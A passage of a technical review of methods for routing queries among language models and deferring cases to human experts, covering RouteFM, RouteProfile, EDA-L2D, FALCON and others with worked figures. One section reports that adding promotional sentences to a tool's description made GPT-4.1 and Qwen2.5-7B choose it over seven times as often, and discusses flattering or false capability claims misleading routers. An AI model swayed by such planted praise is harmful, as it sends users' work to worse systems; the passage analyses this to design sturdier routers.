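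Gemini alone averaged 61.8% on the same nine benchmarks, higher than the unchanged router's 58.9%, though the comparison is rough because the test questions weren't identical. Huang and colleagues had set the router to ignore cost in this experiment, so price was no reason to avoid Gemini. Sending every question to Gemini might well have worked better than using the router.

The selection rate also doesn't show that the descriptions guided the choice. The models left from the original pool were ones the router had learned to use less, so it might have chosen almost any new model over them, regardless of its description.

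Besides the descriptions, the router's inputs include each model's measured accuracy and cost on different types of question, calculated from training data. Huang and colleagues don't explain what they supplied for the replacement models. If they supplied measured results, the experiment tested something closer to UniRoute's cluster error rates than to written descriptions.

### A test with swapped descriptions

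A simple control would keep the models, questions and router the same but swap the newcomers' descriptions. Suppose one new model is right on 80% of programming questions and 40% of maths questions, and another has the reverse record. Half of the questions are of each type, and the router sends all of them to these two models:

| | Accuracy, true descriptions | Accuracy, swapped descriptions | Queries sent to a new model |
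|---|---|---|---|
| Router that follows the text | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| Router that ignores the text | 60% | 60% | 100% |

A large fall after the swap would show that the router used the descriptions. The selection rate is 100% in every case, so it can't distinguish between the two routers. Another test could add false praise to the weaker model's description and measure how many more queries that model receives.

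Neither Router-R1 nor RLCascadeRouter reports such a control. The closest is an experiment on how language models choose software tools. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) offers a model two identical tools and edits the description of one. When an added sentence called that tool the most effective for the purpose and urged its use whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used it more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than eleven.

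The result may not fully apply to trained routers. The tools were identical, so choosing the better-advertised one did no harm, and the models hadn't trained on the outcomes of their choices. A router could learn to discount praise if its training included boastful descriptions of poor models. Router-R1 had little chance to learn this because its descriptions praise every model.

The problem is worse when outsiders can add their own models. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) considers open networks in which anyone can publish an AI agent for others to call. The usual formats list an agent's skills and how to call them, but not how often it succeeds. A reliable agent and an overconfident one can therefore have the same advertisement.

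### Descriptions based on results

Published benchmark scores are harder to inflate than general praise. *RouteProfile* (Xu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) combines these scores with a model's description and family, such as Llama or Mistral, in a graph that links each model to its family and to the benchmarks it was tested on. A new model's profile can then draw on what is known about related models.

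Xu and colleagues trained two routers on seven models, then added an eighth, Mistral-Small-24B, without changing the routers' weights. They measured the share of all queries that the router sent to the new model and the new model answered correctly. With a plain-text profile, this share was zero for both routers. With numerical profiles computed from the graph, it was 28.3% for one router and 41.1% for the other.

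This measure is more informative than a selection rate, because it counts only correct answers. But it doesn't show whether an older model would also have got those questions right. The results also varied a lot with the design. The second router's share was 19.8% when information travelled one link through the graph, 7.9% with two links and 41.1% with three. Each figure comes from a single run, and an owner adding a model wouldn't know in advance which setting would work.

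A router's overall accuracy can reveal little about how much it uses a new model. With one profile, the first router scored 61.2% overall, although the new model correctly answered only 2% of the queries. With another, the new model correctly answered 27.2%, but the overall score was just 62.4%. Router-R1's score could therefore have stayed steady even if it almost never used its two new models.

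In a separate test with an untrained router, adding a model's family to its benchmark scores raised accuracy from 50.0% to 55.1% with one type of profile. Developers can't easily misstate a model's family, but they can choose which benchmark scores to publish, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the profiles.

The description can also be based on a short trial instead of the developer's claims. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gives each model ten tasks, and a second language model writes a description from the tasks, the attempts and whether they succeeded. But ten tasks is a small sample. A model that succeeds 70% of the time will complete five or fewer of ten tasks about 15% of the time, and its description may then make it sound mediocre.

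Su and colleagues also vary the available models and their prices during training, so that the router can't rely on a fixed pool. They had found that models not trained for routing made biased choices: GPT-5 passed most of its work to GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. A good description of a new model may be of little use to a router biased in this way.

### One router trained on many pools

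RouteFM uses a model's graded answers directly, rather than a text description. Lai and Ye (2026), in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, trained it on four public collections with about 1.7 million graded answers to some 212,000 questions. Each of the 160,000 short training exercises drew 6 to 24 models from a single task and supplied between 8 and 1,024 graded answers per model as context. RouteFM then had to choose models for 16 to 32 other questions.

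RouteFM's context for each model is a list of questions the model has already answered, with a score and a relative cost for each answer. RouteFM receives the questions as embeddings. It never receives a model's name, developer or size, and the order of the models changes from one exercise to the next, so it can distinguish models only by their records.

To route a question, RouteFM does the following:

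1. It turns each graded answer into a list of 256 numbers that combines the question's meaning with the score and cost. The same high score can thus count differently for a maths question and a cooking question.
2. Using attention, it condenses each model's record into a profile of 24 such lists. Nobody assigns them meanings like "maths" or "coding"; training determines what they represent.
3. It picks out the parts of the profile that matter for the new question. It also looks back at the individual graded answers, because the profile may have lost some detail.
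4. A further attention network compares all the available models with one another.
5. It predicts each model's score and relative cost, and chooses the model with the highest predicted score minus λ times the predicted cost.

Training rewards accurate predictions and a correct ranking of the models. It also penalises the score lost through bad choices. If model e would score y_e on a question, and π_e is the weight that the router's predictions give that model, this loss is

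$$\max_e y_e-\sum_e \pi_e\,y_e$$

For example, if two models would score 1 and 0, and the router gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is 0.3. An error in a predicted score adds to this part of the loss only if it moves weight to a worse model.

### How many graded answers RouteFM needs

Lai and Ye tested RouteFM on MMR-Bench, which they had kept out of training. It contains about 10,000 questions with images, along with nine models' answers. They compared RouteFM with ten other methods, including UniRoute and nearest neighbours, and gave every method the same graded answers. The simplest method ignored the question and always chose the model with the best average in the context.

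| Graded answers per model | RouteFM | Best other method | Best average in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73.2% | 71.0% | 70.7% |
| 16 | 74.6% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| 32 | 74.9% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 64 | 75.0% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| 40% of the data | 76.1% | 76.1% | 75.8% |

RouteFM's lead was 2.2 points with eight answers per model but only 0.07 points with 40% of the data. This makes sense because what it learned from earlier models helps most when there is little evidence about the current ones. UniRoute scored 69.9% with eight answers, which are too few to measure error rates in several clusters, but it nearly matched RouteFM when data were plentiful. On new questions from tasks RouteFM had trained on, RouteFM's lead similarly shrank from 0.8 points with eight answers to 0.1 with 64.

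Lai and Ye split each of MMR-Bench's seven data sets separately, so the eight graded answers used as context apparently come from the same data set as the question. If so, covering all seven would take 56 graded answers per model, and the owner would have to know which kind of question had arrived to supply the right context.

Choosing the model with the best average is a surprisingly strong rule. With 32 or 64 answers, none of the other methods beat it, and two of them matched its scores in every test. RouteFM beat it by 0.4 to 0.6 points with 32 or more answers. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), which compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, finds that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, not which one suits a particular question. RouteFM's results fit that finding. Much of its gain with eight answers may come from a better estimate of which model is strongest on a data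 set.

The change from text to images is also less demanding than it seems. A version of RouteFM that used only the text of each question scored 73.1% with eight answers, almost the same as the full version. With 40% of the data, using the images added 1.2 points.

In a separate comparison, with eight answers per model as context, retraining on the new domain brought no clear benefit. RouteFM scored 75.2% unchanged and 75.1% after extra training on a fifth of the new data. The same network trained from scratch on that fifth scored 74.2%.

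This success depends on RouteFM's training data. When trained without LLMRouterBench, one of the four collections, it scored 69.1% with eight answers, less than the rule that ignores the question. Lai and Ye gave every version the same amount of training, so the variety of the data mattered as well as the quantity.

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier system, ICL-Router, that represents a new model by its results on a small set of questions and needs no retraining. In Lai and Ye's reproduction, ICL-Router transferred badly, scoring 45% to 50% on tasks where the best-average rule scored 61% to 66%. The comparison favours RouteFM, which had trained on those tasks, while ICL-Router had trained on other data. The result is still relevant because an owner's questions may also be unlike anything in a router's training.

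### Adding one model to a familiar pool

Lai and Ye also treated each of the nine MMR-Bench models in turn as the new model. The other eight had 64 graded answers each, and the new model had between 0 and 64. With eight answers from the new model, RouteFM without refitting did better than all the methods that were refitted to the same evidence. With 16, it also did better than it had with only the original eight models. Eight answers may therefore be enough for RouteFM to beat other routers but too few to make the new model worth adding. Lai and Ye treat the results with no answers or one answer only as stress tests.

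### The same idea as the neural process

Like the neural process in L2D-Pop, RouteFM infers a new model's ability from a context set without changing its own weights. The main difference is that RouteFM trained on more varied experts. L2D-Pop learned from ten simulated experts in its image experiments, while RouteFM trained on changing groups of real models across many tasks, which gave it far more chances to learn how a short record relates to later performance.

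RouteFM also compares all available models at once, whereas L2D-Pop judges a single expert against its own classifier. Removing this comparison from RouteFM lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with eight answers.

Like the neural process, RouteFM has no direct measure of how many answers a record contains. A model that is right 75% of the time will get eight out of eight questions right about 10% of the time, so an owner could overuse a new model whose first answers happened to be right until more answers arrive. RouteFM's good results with new models suggest that this does little harm on average.

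### Choosing between descriptions and examples

The approaches differ in what they need and in how a developer could mislead them:

| Router | What it needs about a new model | Reported loss against retraining | Exposure to false or flattering claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router-R1 | A paragraph based on its model card | Not measured | High; the claims go straight into the prompt |
| RLCascadeRouter | A paragraph and an expected cost, perhaps also measured results | 6.6 points, or 9.6 with equal weights | Probably high, but untested |
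| RouteProfile | Its family, description and published scores | Not measured | Moderate; developers choose which scores to publish |
| ToolOrchestra | Ten trial tasks, summarised by another model | Not measured | Low, though the summary may be wrong |
| RouteFM | Eight or more graded answers for each kind of question | None found | None from text, but leaked test questions would inflate the record |

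With only eight graded answers, a leak can greatly distort a model's recorded accuracy. A single memorised answer that would otherwise have been wrong raises it by 12.5 percentage points.

Relying on a description alone makes little sense for short questions, because a language model can answer 56 test questions in minutes. Descriptions make more sense when each trial is slow or expensive. Even then, the safest use is probably to decide which models to try first, so that a false claim in a description wastes a few trials instead of sending live work to the wrong model.

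## What if the expert changes after being described?

A context set describes an expert as they were when they answered it. Suppose a dermatologist got 45 of 50 recorded cases right, but has since fallen to 60% accuracy. A competence profile with a neutral prior would estimate their accuracy at 46/52, or 88%. If the dermatologist then gets six of ten new cases right, the estimate drops only to 52/62, or 84%. The system would keep deferring lesions that its classifier has a 75% chance of getting right, losing 15 percentage points of accuracy on those cases. On average, the estimate would fall below 75% only after 47 new cases.

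The profile's uncertainty doesn't reflect the change because it accounts for chance in a small sample but assumes the expert's accuracy stayed constant. After the ten new cases, its standard deviation is 4.6 points, which puts 60% about five standard deviations below the estimate.

The usual remedy is to discount old answers. If each old case counts as a fraction w of a new one, the estimate after six right answers in ten is

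$$\frac{1+45w+6}{2+50w+10}$$

The table also shows the estimate if the dermatologist hasn't changed and gets nine of the ten right:

| Weight of each old case | Six of ten new cases right | Nine of ten new cases right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 85% |
| 0 | 58% | 83% |

Discounting helps the system detect a decline sooner, but it also makes false alarms more likely. A dermatologist who is still right 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer of ten cases right. With a weight of 0.1, the estimate would then be 74% or lower, and the system would wrongly stop deferring the lesion. The best weight depends on how quickly experts change, which can't be estimated from a single context set.

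In normal use, the system gets new answers only for the cases it defers, and only once someone has established the true label. If it stops deferring to a dermatologist who made errors in the morning, it gets no evidence of whether the dermatologist does better in the afternoon. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

### Following one expert through a session

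Mou and colleagues propose EDA-L2D, a method that makes the deferral score depend on time. Cases arrive in a sequence, and the expert's chance of being right on case x at position t is a_t(x). The true labels don't depend on time, so a_t(x) is the only part of the usual rule that changes. Drift in the expert's accuracy therefore changes the deferral decision only if a_t(x) crosses the classifier's confidence.

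The simpler of two versions has a separate deferral output for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next. Its inputs for each case are the image's features and whether the expert's last known answer was right. During training, the network receives this outcome for every case, but in use it receives a new one only after a deferral and otherwise reuses the last.

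Mou and colleagues prove that the softmax loss is consistent for both versions, provided the recurrent network is flexible enough and the expert's history carries no extra information about the true label. The proof takes the history as given, so it doesn't cover the switch from complete histories in training to incomplete ones in use. The rule is optimal only for the current case and doesn't account for what a deferral would reveal about the expert.

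For the main test they chose three annotators from CIFAR-10H whose accuracy had changed sharply over 200 pictures. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated. Annotator 1004 dropped to about 15% for a while and recovered, and annotator 54 improved, then declined late in the session. Each became an accuracy curve over 50 steps, and a simulated expert followed the curve, whatever the picture. System accuracy was as follows:

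| Method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| One deferral output per step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The last row matters most for a new expert. Withholding all information about whether the expert was right reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, so nearly all the gain came from learning during training when the expert's performance would change. The network could predict roughly when annotator 454 would start to fail because it had trained on hundreds of sequences that followed the same curve. No such curve is available for a new expert, such as a dermatologist who started this week.

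Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the time-blind rule, though the last could be due to chance. But the training curves came from those same 200 answers, so the network's training data again included when each person would do worse. A stricter test would train on one session and replay another, but CIFAR-10H has only one session per annotator.

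Feedback becomes more useful when the expert departs from the timetable. In one test, the expert's accuracy dropped by an extra 15 points for five steps. Feedback then added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three annotators, compared with 0.37, 0.03 and 0.05 without the drop. Even so, for annotator 1004 the network's lead over the time-blind rule shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74 during the drop. In another test, the session ran ten steps longer than any in training. For annotator 54, the recurrent network fell 1.6 points behind the time-blind rule when the expert's accuracy was ten points lower than at step 50. The simpler version, which reused its last output, stayed slightly ahead.

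Two further experiments used chest X-rays and tweets that might contain hate speech. On the tweets, with invented curves over ten steps, the recurrent network gained 0.9 to 1.4 points. On the X-rays, both versions raised the average AUC from about 0.79 to 0.84 for one simulated radiologist and from 0.77 to 0.81 for another. Mou and colleagues took the shape of the X-ray curves from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely each trainee's draft matched the version reviewed by senior staff. They rescaled the curves to the accuracy of real radiologists, between about 70% and 89%, and found that the drift was then too small to change the deferral decisions. They therefore amplified it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, and describe the result as a stress test. For radiologists whose accuracy varies as little as in the unamplified curves, a rule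 that ignores time might do just as well.

Mou and colleagues suggest combining their method with L2D-Pop by learning patterns of drift from many experts, so that a few observations would indicate how a new expert is likely to change. They don't compare the two methods.

### Treating each referral as a cause of fatigue

If work tires people, deferring a case also affects later cases. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON around this idea. Accuracy in their model depends on workload ρ, the number of cases the expert has already handled in the session. It rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

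$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}}$$

In the second phase, L is the session length, ρ̄L is the workload at which the decline is half complete, and k sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, the expert peaks at 100% after 10 cases, then falls to 98% after 50, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

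A rule that treats each case separately can tire an expert on cases the classifier would handle almost as well. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time now but will be right only 80% of the time after one more case. The classifier has an 88% chance of being right on the present case and a 50% chance on the next. Deferring whenever the expert is currently better sends both cases to the expert, for an expected 1.7 right answers. Leaving the first case to the classifier and deferring the second gives 1.78, because the expert is still 90% accurate on the second case.

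FALCON models such trade-offs as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of choices subject to limits. The state consists of the current case and the expert's workload so far, which increases by one with each deferral. For each case, FALCON chooses the classifier or the expert, and a correct answer gives a reward of 1. The number of deferrals must stay between two limits, for instance 55% and 65% of cases. FALCON is trained by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, with a penalty that grows whenever it defers too many or too few cases.

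Zhang and colleagues also released a benchmark, FA-L2D, with four image data sets and adjustable fatigue curves. On CIFAR-100, training drew each expert's curve at random from a range, and accuracy always declined towards 40% to 50%. The table gives average system accuracy across all deferral rates for three fatigue patterns that the methods had not specifically trained on:

| Method | Stays above 80% | Normal fatigue | Rapid fatigue |
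|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 79.7% | 76.2% | 71.7% |
| Fixed rule, trained jointly with the classifier | 77.3% | 70.8% | 63.9% |
| Fixed rule, trained separately | 75.2% | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| L2D-Pop | 76.4% | 70.4% | 64.4% |
| Competence profiles | 72.2% | 66.5% | 62.3% |

FALCON's lead over L2D-Pop grows from 3.3 points with an expert who barely tires to 7.3 with one whose accuracy falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 steps. In every column, at least one fixed rule beats both methods that describe the expert, so a description that ignores fatigue was of little use here. The profiles also had few recorded answers per class, because CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes. On the benchmark's other three data sets, where experts tired less or there were fewer classes, FALCON led the next-best method by only 0.9 to 1.5 points.

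Part of FALCON's lead comes from knowing the workload, which the other methods weren't given. To check how much, Zhang and colleagues added a workload estimate and the same kind of memory to a fixed rule. These additions helped when the system deferred few cases and hurt when it deferred many. FALCON stayed ahead throughout, so planning over the whole session seems to matter too.

The claim that FALCON generalises to unseen experts rests on a single policy that it applies to all of them. Its inputs are the image and the workload, and don't include whether the expert's answers were right, so it can't tell a person who tires quickly from one who tires slowly. The policy is robust, since retraining on the exact fatigue pattern gained at most 0.7 points in the three tests. But it stands in for individual fatigue patterns much as the average expert stands in for individual skill. If a radiologist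 is ill, or makes more mistakes for any reason unrelated to workload, FALCON can't respond.

All the people in these experiments are simulated. Their accuracy is the same for easy and hard cases, every case tires them equally, and they recover only between sessions. To check against clinical data, Zhang and colleagues took a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They applied this curve to a simulated expert reading images of colon tissue, and FALCON again did best. The check shows that the assumed curves can resemble a real one, but not how a radiologist would perform with FALCON choosing the cases.

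### Do radiologists tire in this way?

The largest study of the question, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no such decline. It analysed screening mammograms from 1,069,566 women, read by 360 specialists in ordinary English practice. The share of cancers detected didn't change over 200 consecutive readings without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over those readings, the share of women called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms, and the average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55.

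This is the opposite of the workshop result that Mou and colleagues cite, in which radiologists correctly cleared fewer healthy patients as the morning went on. One study measured the effect of time of day, and the other measured the effect of time since a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also argue that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment and no patient is at risk. But the readers in their study set their own pace and chose when to take breaks, so the result may not hold where software decides when the next case arrives.

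Designers of a deferral system can't assume the size or even the direction of the drift. Using FALCON's curves in this screening programme would move cases away from readers just as their false alarms became rarer. The change also differed between classes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers became less willing to call a woman back, without becoming better or worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. In a Norwegian programme they discuss, the same tendency came with a small drop in cancers found, about 5% over the first 100 cases. Separate recent figures for healthy women and women with cancer would show such a trade-off, which a single accuracy figure that changes with workload would hide.

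### Learning each newcomer from scratch

A system can also adapt to change by continuing to learn during use. The online method of Dang and colleagues, which restricts each choice to the experts on duty, updates its weights after every case. It doesn't need a context set or a population of training experts. Each expert's row of weights starts at zero, and the system learns about each expert only from the cases it sends them.

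It also learns only whether the chosen answer was right, so it has to make some choices at random. With the settings behind the general guarantee, it chooses at random with probability one half at first and still 10% at the thousandth case, spreading these choices evenly over the labels and the available experts. In a clinic with three possible diagnoses and three doctors on duty, about one patient in 20 would at that point receive a random diagnosis. This would be unacceptable, but a clinic could limit the random choices to choosing among doctors.

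The guarantee is a limit on *regret*, the total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. For n labels, n_e distinct experts and T cases, the abstract that Dang and colleagues published with the conference version gives a regret of order

$$(n+n_e)\,T^{2/3}$$

Dividing by T gives the average extra loss per case, which shrinks in proportion to (n + n_e)/T^{1/3}. The count n_e includes every expert who has ever been available, even those who have left. For a clinic with three diagnoses and three doctors, n + n_e is six. If six more doctors pass through, the total doubles, and keeping the same limit on average loss takes eight times as many cases. A revised version of the paper replaces n + n_e with (n + n_e)^{3/2}, leaving aside a limit on the size of the weights, so doubling the total takes about 23 times as many cases.

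These are upper limits, so adding a newcomer may reduce performance much less than this. The experiments don't measure that effect. In the main one, three simulated experts helped classify 100,000 news articles by topic, and the topics they knew changed along the way. Overall accuracy kept rising during the change, but no new experts joined. The guarantee also offers limited protection against drift, because it compares the system with a fixed rule. If the inputs don't show that a doctor is getting worse, even the best fixed rule will handle the decline badly, so a system can match it without adapting well.

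Still, the growing bound reflects a weakness of starting from zero. The system can't use what it learned about eight dermatologists when a ninth arrives. L2D-Pop can, provided the ninth resembles the others. Starting from zero makes more sense when each expert handles thousands of cases, or when newcomers have little in common with earlier experts. With high turnover and few cases per person, most experts would leave before the system had learned much about them.

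The two approaches can also be combined. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, divide what the system knows about its experts into a shared part, which affects all of them, and a private part for each. Their experts are forecasting models that predict a number, such as tomorrow's demand. When the system consults expert k, it also revises its expectation for expert ℓ:

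$$\mu_\ell^{+}=\mu_\ell+\frac{\sigma_{\ell k}}{\sigma_{kk}}\,(d_k-\mu_k)$$

Here d_k is how far expert k's forecast departs from a reference forecast, μ_k and μ_ℓ are the departures the system expected from experts k and ℓ, σ_kk is the variance of d_k, and σ_ℓk is the covariance between d_k and d_ℓ. If both departures have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8, a forecast from k that is 10 units higher than expected raises the expectation for ℓ by 8 units and removes 64% of the variance in that expectation, without anyone consulting ℓ.

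The shared part can be applied to a new expert as soon as someone supplies figures for how closely that expert follows the group. The experiments tested experts who left and came back, not new ones. On the Jena data set, updating an absent expert's estimate instead of resetting it on return lowered the system's cost by only 0.3%, from 2.915 to 2.906. The best competing method had a cost of 3.089, so most of the system's advantage came from its other parts.

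For human experts, a component shared across experts could detect the effect of a new scanner that makes everyone's job harder. It would help much less with a dermatologist who is getting worse while colleagues are not. The system could learn little about the decline from the colleagues' answers, so it would have to keep sending that dermatologist some cases to detect it.
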